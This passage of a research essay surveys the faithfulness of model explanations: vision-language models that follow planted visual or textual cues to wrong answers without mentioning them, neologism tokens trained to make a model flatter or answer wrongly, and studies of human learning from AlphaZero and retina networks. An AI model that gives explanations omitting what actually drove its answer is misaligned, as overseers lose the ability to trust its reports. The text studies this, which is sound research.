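Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned hints in the text fairly often. They mentioned cues in the image less often, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. The other models hardly mentioned any of the cues. Giving the models solved examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer did not make them mention it more often.

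A thick box is easy to see and name, so the models did not leave it out for lack of a word. The result resembles the stocking experiment, in which people's choices depended on position but nobody gave position as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Nisbett and Wilson's: models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable, as it would for a hint but not for the thickness of a line.

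Balasubramanian and colleagues found the same contrast with cues that nobody had added. In Waterbirds, a collection of images of water birds and land birds, some birds appear in front of the wrong kind of scenery. All the models tested reported using the scenery in a substantial share of cases. CelebA consists of portraits of celebrities, and more of the women than the men are blond. No model gave gender as a reason for its answer about hair colour, although many mentioned gender in their reasoning. The researchers call gender a subtle cue, but the models that mentioned it had detected it. They probably left it out of their stated reasons because it would be a bad reason. This is a hypothesis, and Balasubramanian and colleagues say they have no theory of why models mention some cues more than others.

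Even if the model never mentions the cue, a reader can sometimes tell that something is wrong because the model reasons towards the right answer and then abruptly gives the other one. One model wrote that a door was nearer to the foreground than a refrigerator, then answered that the refrigerator was closer to the camera. Such contradictions were less common with the visual cues, where a warning would have been most useful.

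### Mentioning a cue and following it anyway

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that starts to mention a misleading cue also resists it. The tests used scenes of coloured polygons, recoloured objects in everyday photographs, and questions about art style and visual similarity. The image cue was a set of marks that pointed to a wrong answer, and the text cue was a written hint. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple. When the marks pointed to red, it answered "red" and didn't mention the marks, although the polygon was still purple.

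The experiment compared the image cue alone with the image and text cues together, using only scenes the model had got right without any cue. The table gives the results for polygons. An error is silent if the model chose the endorsed wrong answer and mentioned neither cue.

| Model | Scenes | Errors, image cue | Silent errors, image cue | Errors, both cues | Silent errors, both cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
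| Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, adding the hint raised the error rate from 88% to 98% and cut the rate of silent errors from 80% to 12%. Someone who measured only how often the model disclosed a cue would have thought it had improved. Two of the other models showed the same pattern, but Gemma 3 made more silent errors. On the recoloured photographs, both kinds of error increased in all four models. The Qwen2.5-VL pattern is therefore possible but not general. It also doesn't show that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it, because the added hint was both a stronger influence and easier to mention.

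The drop in silent errors also obscures how often Qwen2.5-VL's explanations left out the marks. In its 49 errors with both cues, the model mentioned only the written hint in 35 cases, only the marks in three, both cues in five and neither in six. An explanation that mentions only the hint would count as disclosure, even though the marks had misled the model in 44 of the 50 scenes when there was no hint. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test whether the model could identify the marks, so they can't say whether it failed to notice them or noticed them and didn't report them.

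Asking Qwen2.5-VL to state its visual evidence and mention any cues did not reliably help. On 40 polygon scenes, silent errors fell from six to none, but the model still chose the wrong answer 39 times. On 65 recoloured photographs, errors rose from 83% to 95% with the same request.

Smaller runs with commercial models gave mixed results. On questions about art style and similarity, GPT-6 Luna switched to the endorsed wrong answer in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned a cue. On the recoloured photographs, it followed the cues in none of the 48 scenes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. The samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that older and open models are not the only ones that follow a cue to a wrong answer without mentioning it.

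Rahimiakbar and colleagues also examined whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues, gave Qwen2.5-VL the start of a response to each, and had it choose the answer. It was right three times when given the reasoning it had written under the influence of the cues, and 30 times when given the reasoning it had written for the same photograph without cues. It was right 38 times when given only its earlier answer and no reasoning, but only once when given the uncued reasoning with anything that identified the answer removed. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the answer contained in the reasoning, not from the reasons given for it. However, the stripped versions contained mostly generic remarks, so good visual reasoning might still be useful.

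## Coining new words and teaching cues by example

Explainers have to use existing words, even for a feature that none of them fits, unless they coin a new word or teach people the cue from examples without naming it. Researchers have tried both, though mostly with language models, chess and medical photographs rather than everyday image classifiers.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. If so, using an existing word for a machine's concept will mislead people. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment"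 with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the human and machine concepts probably differ in ways nobody has worked out. The word "texture" similarly misled readers of the cue-conflict experiments when they gave it their own meaning.

A new word also has to be precise enough to be informative and general enough to be used, as "doomscroll" is. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" conveys very little. By this standard, a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs is too detailed to be a word, and "uses texture" is too vague to tell one coat of fur from another.

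Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim allow that a long description may always be able to stand in for a missing word, but they still see a use for new words because people can't combine long descriptions the way they combine "house" with other words to get "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also concede that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They argue that a successful new word names something a learner can't yet grasp alone but could grasp with help.

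### Training a new token

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and look up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a token and train it as follows:

1. Choose a concept, such as flattery, and have a strong language model write flattering answers to 700 ordinary questions, three for each.
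2. Add a new token to a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and start it off with the embedding of a neutral word such as "single".
3. At the end of each question, ask for "a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap.
4. Adjust the token's embedding, and nothing else in the model, until this request makes the flattering answers more probable.
5. Ask the model what the token means.

For step 4, let r be the logarithm of an answer's probability now divided by its probability under the original model. Write r₁ for the flattering answer and r₂ for the answer the model would usually give. The loss is

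−log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) − log σ(βr₁),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The first term falls as the flattering answer gains on the usual one. The second falls as the flattering answer becomes more probable in its own right, so the training can't succeed merely by making the usual answer less likely.

Nothing in the training describes flattery in words, so it is surprising that step 5 produces anything sensible. To test the descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put each one into the request in place of the token and measured

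gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score).

They call this plug-in evaluation. Results in the table are percentages. To get the long descriptions, they asked twelve questions about the token and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies.

| Concept | New token | Long description | Best single synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
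| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The oddest description came from an early trial with one-sentence answers, in which Gemma's list of ten synonyms for the token included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, since no person would take "lack" to mean "brief". Both models come from Google, so the association may be less widespread than it looks.

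Some of the other odd synonyms may be left over from step 2. The token for short answers started as "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as its synonyms. The token for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both sets of synonyms describe the starting word better than the concept.

Leftovers can't explain every case, though. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, with tokens that started as "general". For a token trained on answers suitable for children, the model suggested "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". When asked to describe such answers, it also occasionally invented words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily".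 Park and colleagues suspect these were garbled attempts to write the new token, which Hewitt and colleagues had prevented their model from doing.

The long descriptions did much better, but they may not all be self-descriptions. The questions about the token included the request for "a ___ answer", so Gemma often showed the behaviour while describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the "like" token, Gemini detected how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. An outsider could have done that without access to what the token meant to Gemma. Nisbett and Wilson used the same comparison with outsiders to expose guesswork.

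A description can also score well without being accurate. For the token trained on wrong answers, the condensed description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It closed 127% of the gap, but the score measures only how wrong the answers are, so gibberish scores well even if the token itself would have produced fluent mistakes.

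All seven concepts in the table had ordinary names before anyone trained tokens for them. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a token for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer, a property with no ordinary name. The token produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a token can control a property that is hard to name. However, the plug-in results don't cover this token, for which a good description would have been most informative.

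Following a word is also different from recognizing what it stands for. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a token on 20 paragraphs that defined "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact, with the token in place of the word. They then used the token to tell Llama 3.1 8B not to generate hallucinations while it answered 1,000 factual questions. False answers fell from 28.7% to 21.9%, but correct ones also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. It did not get better at recognizing which of its answers would be false. The ordinary word "hallucinations" had a similar effect.

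### Chess ideas without names

People may be able to learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that people don't have.

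They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers looked for a direction v in its activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ are the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ those along a worse one. The direction then stands for something that the preferred plan increases. (For something the plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.)

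Most of these directions were of no use for teaching. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could, or better.

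Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each worked on three or four. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

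Of the 13 concepts, scores improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report the average gain as statistically significant, but the evidence is weak. If training had no effect, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that at least eight of the ten changes were improvements. There was also no comparison group. Anyone who has just studied a dozen strange solutions may look for strange moves in the next puzzle, whatever its concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players of this standard already search for such moves. Testing each grandmaster on concepts they had not studied would have helped to show whether this explained the gain. The experiment with network students did include a comparison, and training on random positions taught them much less.

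Counting correct moves is a crude measure of learning. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* mentions that grandmasters in the final round often wrote about AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which counted as a failure. In the first round, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but missed an important idea behind it, which counted as a success.

The concepts are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, lets Black chase it away with a pawn, and retreats it to a square it could have reached at once. Although this appears to waste a move, it lures the pawn forward and weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares to push a pawn away from White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two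 puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied these puzzles went from solving none of four to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues add that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like old ones, and that a truly new concept may need its own term.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, offer a closer parallel to image classifiers. Networks can tell a patient's sex from them, although clinicians knew of no clear difference between male and female retinas. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.93, which means that the network gives a random male eye a higher "male" score than a random female eye 93% of the time. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* gives the best result as 0.97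 and notes that even heat maps had not revealed which factors mattered. It compares the problem to chess programs that find the best move without anyone knowing why it is best.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network to get ideas about how men's and women's retinas differ, then tested those ideas separately. They trained the network on about 3,300 photographs, then looked at heat maps and at photographs altered to make its "male" or "female" score as high as possible. The "male" versions had more tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From these images they formed 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up on another 400. On average, men's eyes had longer vessels with more branches and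 junctions, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

They then taught the difference to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. In about 15 minutes, the participants saw a short illustrated presentation of the features and practised on 50 pairs of photographs with the correct answers shown. In the test, they had to pick the man's eye in each of 100 pairs, without feedback.

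| | Before training | During practice | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and clearly learned something, but it's unclear whether they learned it from the descriptions or the examples, because everyone got both. The descriptions alone may not have been enough, because the five differences were small in the set of 400 photographs, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, using the largest difference would identify the man's eye in only about 58% of random pairs. Four of the five concern blood vessels and probably overlap, so combining them might not add much. Participants may therefore have learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had described, or the test pairs may have differed more than those 400 photographs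 did.

The network had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. An AUC is directly comparable with a person's score on pairs, so the trained participants did about as well as the network did on its weaker test set. Both of the network's scores are far below the 0.97 of a network trained on over 500 times as many photographs. Most of the cues that the best networks use therefore haven't been taught to people, and may not have been named. Delavari and colleagues also didn't change the vessels in a photograph and check the network's answer, so although the five features are true of the photographs, the network is only suspected of using them.

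### What a new word conveys

Suppose somebody calls the pattern of 10,000 faintly lighter and darker pixels "blen". A listener learns nothing from the word without a computer and a list of which pixels are lighter and which are darker. Looking at a thousand blen pictures wouldn't help, because they look like all the others. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make a similar point. They write that people "will not be able to reason over adversarial examples", and use this as a reason to doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts. They propose coining words for concepts that a learner can grasp. This is sensible, but it means the proposal helps least with the cues that are hardest to explain.

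A trained token has a different problem. It prompts Gemma to give flattering answers, but a reader sees only a long list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues would have the model translate the token and use plug-in evaluation to catch bad translations, but that evaluation tests how a description affects a model. "Lack" does well on that test but would mislead any person who read it. To find out whether a description works for readers, researchers would have to ask people to use it to pick out the answers that the token produced. None of the neologism experiments did this.

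The chess and retina studies tested people, but someone can choose the correct move or eye without being able to say what sets it apart. Schut and colleagues deliberately avoided descriptions because methods for generating them can fail. People may also find the words later. Delavari and colleagues cite a study by Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that was thought to require long experience. Once somebody had done the hard part of finding a simple visual difference and had explained it, novices did as well as professionals. This is encouraging for the retina, where some of the rule is already known, but not every skill learned from examples has a simple rule behind it.

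A coined word could get its meaning from examples, even without a rule. Dutch speakers use *gezelligheid*, a kind of warmth and cosiness among people, without needing a definition that would satisfy a foreigner. If two groups learned a cue from different sets of pictures and then agreed about which new pictures showed it, they could name it and use the name with one another, though an outsider would have to learn the cue from pictures too.

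### Which image cues this could reach

Texture is the best candidate for new words because people can see most surfaces well enough to compare them, as dog breeders do with coats. A researcher could collect patches that strongly activate one feature of a classifier, teach people to sort them, and coin a word for whatever they learn. The word would still be less precise than the network's table of averages. Disagreements about texture in cue-conflict images also suggest that people might need some training before they agreed on how to use it.

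Backgrounds need fewer new words because words like "beach" and "lawn" already exist, but new terms could help with the differences those words miss. For instance, people might learn from examples to tell the insect backgrounds that often mislead a network from the majority that rarely do. With practice, they might also get better at guessing a missing object from its surroundings, a task on which AlexNet beat untrained volunteers.

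The neologism experiments all used text, so the method would need adapting for either cue. One could train a new token in a vision-language model on photographs that do and don't activate the classifier's feature, then ask that model what the token means. The token could draw only on information that the model's own image encoder passes on. The model's description would be a hypothesis about the classifier, and an intervention would still be needed to test it.

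For now, examples mostly can't teach people non-robust features, because people can't see the differences they would need to learn. People guess slightly better than chance about altered images, which suggests that some of these patterns are not completely invisible. Where eyesight is the obstacle, people could try to learn classes from pictures with stretched contrast, like the nearly blank photographs that Yin and colleagues made readable. This would probably not help with a pattern of scattered signs, which would look like noise at any contrast. If the feature is a flaw in a single network, ordinary photographs contain nothing for people to learn.

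## Whether a plain-language account of these cues can avoid rationalization

Some cues will probably never have a word that people can apply by eye. The cases so far give a way to check whether everyday sentences about such cues are always rationalizations.

| Cue | Can people see it? | Ordinary word | Technical description | Does changing it change the model's output? | What went wrong in words |
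| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texture | Mostly | "Texture", "furry" | Averages of filter responses | Yes, but tests disagree about how much | Readers gave "texture" their own meaning |
| Background | Yes | "Background", "beach" | All pixels outside the object | Yes | The word leaves open what in the scene matters |
| Non-robust features | Hardly | Usually none | A formula for the whole group, rarely one for a single feature | Yes, through perturbations | "Fine detail" was inaccurate |
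| Traces of a picture's original size | Hardly | "Resolution" | Width in pixels and method of resizing | Partly, in textures drawn by a program | GPT-4o described scenes and products |
| Branches, for one internal feature | Yes | "Branches" | A direction in the activations | Unknown; researchers activated the feature itself | The explainer named a bird |
| Thick box around an object | Yes | "Thick" | Line width | Yes, for some models | Models almost never mentioned it |

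Missing words can't be the only cause of rationalization, because it also happens with cues that have names. The explainer named a bird when the cue was branches, and the models gave other reasons when the cue was thick boxes. Non-robust features mostly have no names, yet researchers have reported on them without making anything up, by describing the patterns that a given perturbation changes.

Whether the evidence could have changed the explanation matters more than whether the cue has a word. GPT-4o read captions, and would have written the same points whatever cues the classifier used. The explainer that named the bird had evidence about the feature, but its photographs would have looked much the same whether the feature responded to birds or to branches. A missing word still makes rationalization more likely, because there is usually a sensible word for something nearby.

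### The argument from patterns that people can't perceive

The claim by Ilyas and colleagues that explanations of normally trained networks can't be both meaningful to people and faithful suggests that the problem goes deeper. They don't set out the steps, but the strongest version of the argument is probably this:

1. The model's predictions depend partly on patterns that people can't perceive.
2. An explanation that is meaningful to people mentions only patterns that they can grasp.
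3. People can't grasp a pattern that they can't perceive.
4. So a meaningful explanation omits part of what the model used, or puts something else in its place.
5. An explanation that does either of these is not faithful.

The relabelling experiment is good evidence that normally trained networks depend on patterns people can't perceive. The argument is weaker when it claims that people can't understand what they can't perceive. People can't see ultraviolet light, but a botanist can explain that bees find the centre of a flower by its ultraviolet markings, and can photograph the markings with a suitable camera. People can likewise understand "one per cent brighter" without being able to see the difference.

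The argument is valid only if "grasp" has the same meaning throughout, and neither meaning makes all the premises true. If "grasp" means "recognize by eye", people can't grasp most non-robust features, but a meaningful explanation can mention things people can't grasp, as the botanist's does.

The last premise has a different fault. It treats leaving out a cause and replacing it with a false one as equally bad. An explanation that leaves out a cause is incomplete, but it needn't be false. If snow and a broken signal both delayed a train, "the train was late partly because of snow" is true, while blaming a strike that never happened would be false. Omissions can still mislead. If the snow added two minutes and the signal added an hour, a passenger who hears only about the snow will have the wrong idea, so an explanation that says "partly" should also indicate how much.

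We should not expect a complete explanation of a normally trained network to consist only of things people can pick out by eye. This limits how faithful a plain-language explanation can be, but a partial or even false explanation is not necessarily a rationalization. A researcher who reports the wrong cause because a careful test had a hidden flaw has made an ordinary mistake.

### Technical terms, effects and bare test results

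Technical descriptions work well for some cues that have no word. Few people would notice the traces left by enlarging a picture from 100 to 224 pixels, but "the original was small" explains them in ordinary English, and anyone with the original file can check it. A band of frequencies is harder to picture, though a filter can isolate it. The list of 10,000 plus and minus signs is exact, but reading it will not help a person understand the cue.

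Some philosophers regard a feeling of understanding as essential to a successful explanation. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner doubts that explanations in terms of inscrutable features would ever produce this feeling, unless something like an augmented-reality headset let people see the features. The paper's main example is protein folding, where networks that predict how a chain of amino acids will fold may rely on "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread over the whole chain. If scientists could use such a fingerprint to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was more than an artefact, even if nobody found it intuitive.

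People's confidence that they understand a feature is also an unreliable guide to whether they do. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features from six image networks and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, but people's descriptions of its features agreed with one another least, and people were worst at predicting where its features would be active in a new picture. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 across the six networks, so people had little sense of which features they understood. For avoiding rationalization, a tested description is therefore preferable to an untested one, even if it feels less satisfying.

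A researcher can also describe what a cue does without saying what it is. Long before anyone isolated vitamin C, ships' doctors could say that something in lemons prevented scurvy, which was enough for captains to know what to take on board. The statement "whatever this perturbation adds makes the network answer 'cat'" is informative if the researcher also reports how often this happens, in which pictures, and whether it happens in other networks. Saying that the network answered "cat" because of "a pattern that predicts cats" is close to empty, since this would fit almost any correct answer. Describing a cue by its effect also may not identify it, because a pattern from real photographs and a flaw in one network sometimes have the same effect.

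The most cautious option is to report only the test result, for example that replacing the scene changed the answer in 31 of 40 pictures. A bare result can hardly be a rationalization, but readers tend to add their own cause, as Sevastjanova and El-Assady warn.

The choice of tests can also bring back rationalization. Researchers usually test cues they have thought of, and most of those have names. If they test only the beak, the wings and the sky, every explanation will mention one of these, even if an untested cue accounts for most of the model's accuracy. To guard against this, they can measure how much of the model's behaviour the named cues together explain. Automatic explanation methods need extra care because, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a perturbation can greatly change the explanation without changing the prediction.

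### Training models to use cues that people can grasp

Ilyas and colleagues favour changing the model instead of the explanation. They argue that a robust and interpretable model requires "human priors" in training, meaning assumptions about which patterns matter to people. In their analysis, adversarial training imposes one such prior by discouraging the model from relying on patterns that a small change to the pixels can reverse.

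But some patterns that barely change the pixels are easy to describe. Adversarial training would discourage a network from using a one per cent difference in brightness, for example. It would probably not stop a network from using a high-contrast logo in the corner of every kingfisher photograph, because erasing the logo takes large changes to the pixels. A robust network can therefore still depend on a logo, a lawn or a coat of fur, and someone explaining its kingfisher classifications can still wrongly attribute them to the beak.

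Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked for normally trained counterparts to 186 adversarially trained networks and found one with the same or a similar design for 184 of them. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 7.6 points, or 3.5 for networks trained to withstand a weaker type of attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches in design.

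These are averages, and one ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its counterpart. Bunzel took the normally trained networks' accuracy from published results instead of retraining them, so differences in training methods or data may have widened or narrowed the gaps.

Adversarial training had this drawback and still did not make the networks fully robust. On ImageNet, their average accuracy was 73.1% on ordinary pictures and 46.7% under attack, so small perturbations caused errors on more than a third of the pictures they had classified correctly. Adversarial training apparently reduces reliance on brittle patterns but does not eliminate it.

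It isn't clear whether a robust network must lose some accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although normal training finds a fragile one. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of fragility, the trade-off is fundamental, because superposition lets a network act like a much larger one and a robust network would have to give up this advantage. They add that robustness and interpretability research would then have much the same goal.

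The benefit for explanation is less certain than the drawback. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could work out what individual neurons respond to in nine image networks, including a normal ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. For each neuron, people saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

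When the example pictures were synthetic images made by a program, people did substantially better with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the normal one. When the examples were photographs, most differences between the nine networks were not statistically significant. Some of the improvement with synthetic images may come from clearer pictures rather than simpler neurons. A program that alters a picture to activate a neuron in a normal network tends to produce adversarial speckle, and this happens less in a robust network.

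Language models provide some evidence about larger parts of a network. Elimadi's experiment on small artificial networks did not settle whether adversarial training makes real models easier to interpret. A follow-up, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It gave copies of the model either normal or adversarial further training, then had them choose which of two names should complete a sentence. The adversarially trained copy had 26% fewer active features at the relevant words.

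Elimadi also measured how many of the model's internal connections were enough to reproduce its preference for the correct name:

| Share of the preference reproduced | Normal training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tried only certain numbers of connections, so the figures are approximate. The adversarially trained copy was much easier to account for in detail, but not in rough outline. A plain-language sentence is usually a rough account, so it may gain little from adversarial training. These results come from one task in one language model, and image classifiers may behave differently.

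*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* adds that adversarial training often makes features easier to interpret in images, but not in some other kinds of data. Even if it produced a classifier that was easy to explain, the explanation would apply to the new classifier and wouldn't show why the old one had rejected a particular scan.

### Pointing at a cue without naming it

Philosophers have debated whether people can perceive more than they have concepts for. In 1982, Gareth Evans asked whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart, and assumed that they don't. Someone choosing paint may see that two whites differ without having a concept of either. If so, experience has what philosophers call nonconceptual content.

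John McDowell disagreed. *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* explains his view that a person looking at the paint can say "that shade", and that this phrase expresses a concept exactly as fine-grained as the experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, both sides agree that an account of what people perceive should be faithful to how they apprehend the world, but they disagree about whether this apprehension depends on the concepts people have.

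Christopher Peacocke objected that phrases such as "that shade" don't match experience either, because "that shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" express different concepts, but a person may be seeing the colour in only one way. *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* argues that Peacocke's case fails. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) report in *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* that McDowell later replaced "that shade" with "is coloured thus".

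This objection also applies to image classifiers. A researcher who points at a patch of elephant skin and says "the model uses that texture" has already assumed that the cue is a texture. Saying "the model responds to patches like this" instead would leave open whether colour or small contours matter.

Sean Kelly raises a different problem in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001). He argues that having a concept of a shade, unlike experiencing it, requires being able to recognize the shade again. A shopper may see the difference between two whites on the same card but fail to pick out the right one ten minutes later. *Demonstrative Concepts Without Re-Identification* rejects this requirement.

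An explanation of a classifier needs something like Kelly's condition, whoever is right about experience, because a phrase that picks out the cue only in the photograph on the screen won't help anyone predict what the model will do with the next one. The listener also has to perceive what the speaker is pointing at, so "that pattern" is no use for an invisible perturbation. Stretching the contrast makes the perturbation visible, but people would still have to find it in ordinary photographs.

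Showing people examples is a form of pointing, and the experiments on neurons and features measure how well it works. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who had seen example photographs chose correctly between two new ones about 80% of the time when these were the most and least activating photographs available. Performance fell sharply when the new photographs were only slightly less extreme, in both networks the researchers tested this way.

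People also learn less from the examples than the 80% suggests. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the neuron. For a ResNet-50, people still chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could reach the right answer by working out what the neuron does not respond to.

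Colin and colleagues therefore used a different test. People saw nine photographs with maps of where a feature was active, along with a synthetic image, and clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The median scores for the six networks were between 71 and 86, on a scale where chance is 50. So people can learn from examples to locate many features in new photographs, whether or not they can describe those features.

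Pointing at examples can therefore be only part of an explanation. Nine photographs of birds on branches don't show whether the classifier uses the bird, the branch or neither. Saying "the answer depends on whatever these patches share" would be an explanation if people could find the same thing in new pictures and removing it changed the answer. Having no word for the shared feature would be inconvenient, but the claim could still be true, and a test could show it to be false.

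### Conditions for avoiding rationalization

A sentence about a wordless cue is not a rationalization if it meets these conditions:

- The evidence comes from the model, and would have been different if the model had not used the cue.
- The writer would have changed or dropped the sentence if the evidence had been different.
- Other people can find the cue in new pictures by using a word, an instrument or examples.
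- The sentence doesn't go beyond the evidence about which model, which pictures and how much of the prediction it covers.

If nobody else can find the cue, nobody can repeat the test. If the sentence goes beyond the evidence, the untested part may be a rationalization even though the rest is not. Applied to one sentence from each case, the conditions give these results:

- **"When shape and texture conflict, this ResNet-50 follows texture more often than shape."** This passes, because the experiment could have given the opposite result and other researchers can make the same images. "CNNs use texture" covers many more networks and pictures than the experiment did.
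- **"CLIP called the apple a tennis ball because of the background."** This depends on who wrote it. It is a rationalization from somebody who has only the photograph and the answer. From Janouskova and colleagues, who had also tested a crop, the same words would have some support, but the crop was not a clean test, so "probably" belongs in the sentence.
- **"The network's answers depend partly on faint patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats."** The relabelling experiment supports this for a large set of perturbed pictures. People need a trained network as an instrument to find the patterns. A single perturbation might still exploit a flaw, and "the network detected faint whiskers" would be a guess.
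- **"The classifier answered 'YFCC' because the photograph shows people outdoors."** This fails if it rests on GPT-4o's descriptions, which did not depend on the classifier.
- **"This feature responds to a bird perched on a branch."** This fails because the example photographs did not separate the bird from the branch. "Thin branches" would have better support from an explainer that saw only the active patches, since a feature for birds would have left different patches uncovered.
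- **"The refrigerator is closer because it fills more of the picture."** Suppose a model writes this about a photograph with a thick box around the refrigerator. A researcher can move the thick box to the door and ask again. If the model now answers "the door" and finds an equally sensible reason for that, both reasons are rationalizations.

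## What an honest report says when no human concept fits

A researcher may test every cue that has a name and still leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained. That result is worth publishing, but readers would learn almost nothing from "the model also uses other features". They need to know how large the unexplained part is, how the researcher measured it, and which obvious explanations failed.

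### What to put in the report

A report on a cue without a name should include:

- the model's accuracy, and the kinds of pictures for which it holds;
- each named cue that the researcher changed, and how often the model's answer changed as a result;
- how much of the model's behaviour these cues leave unexplained;
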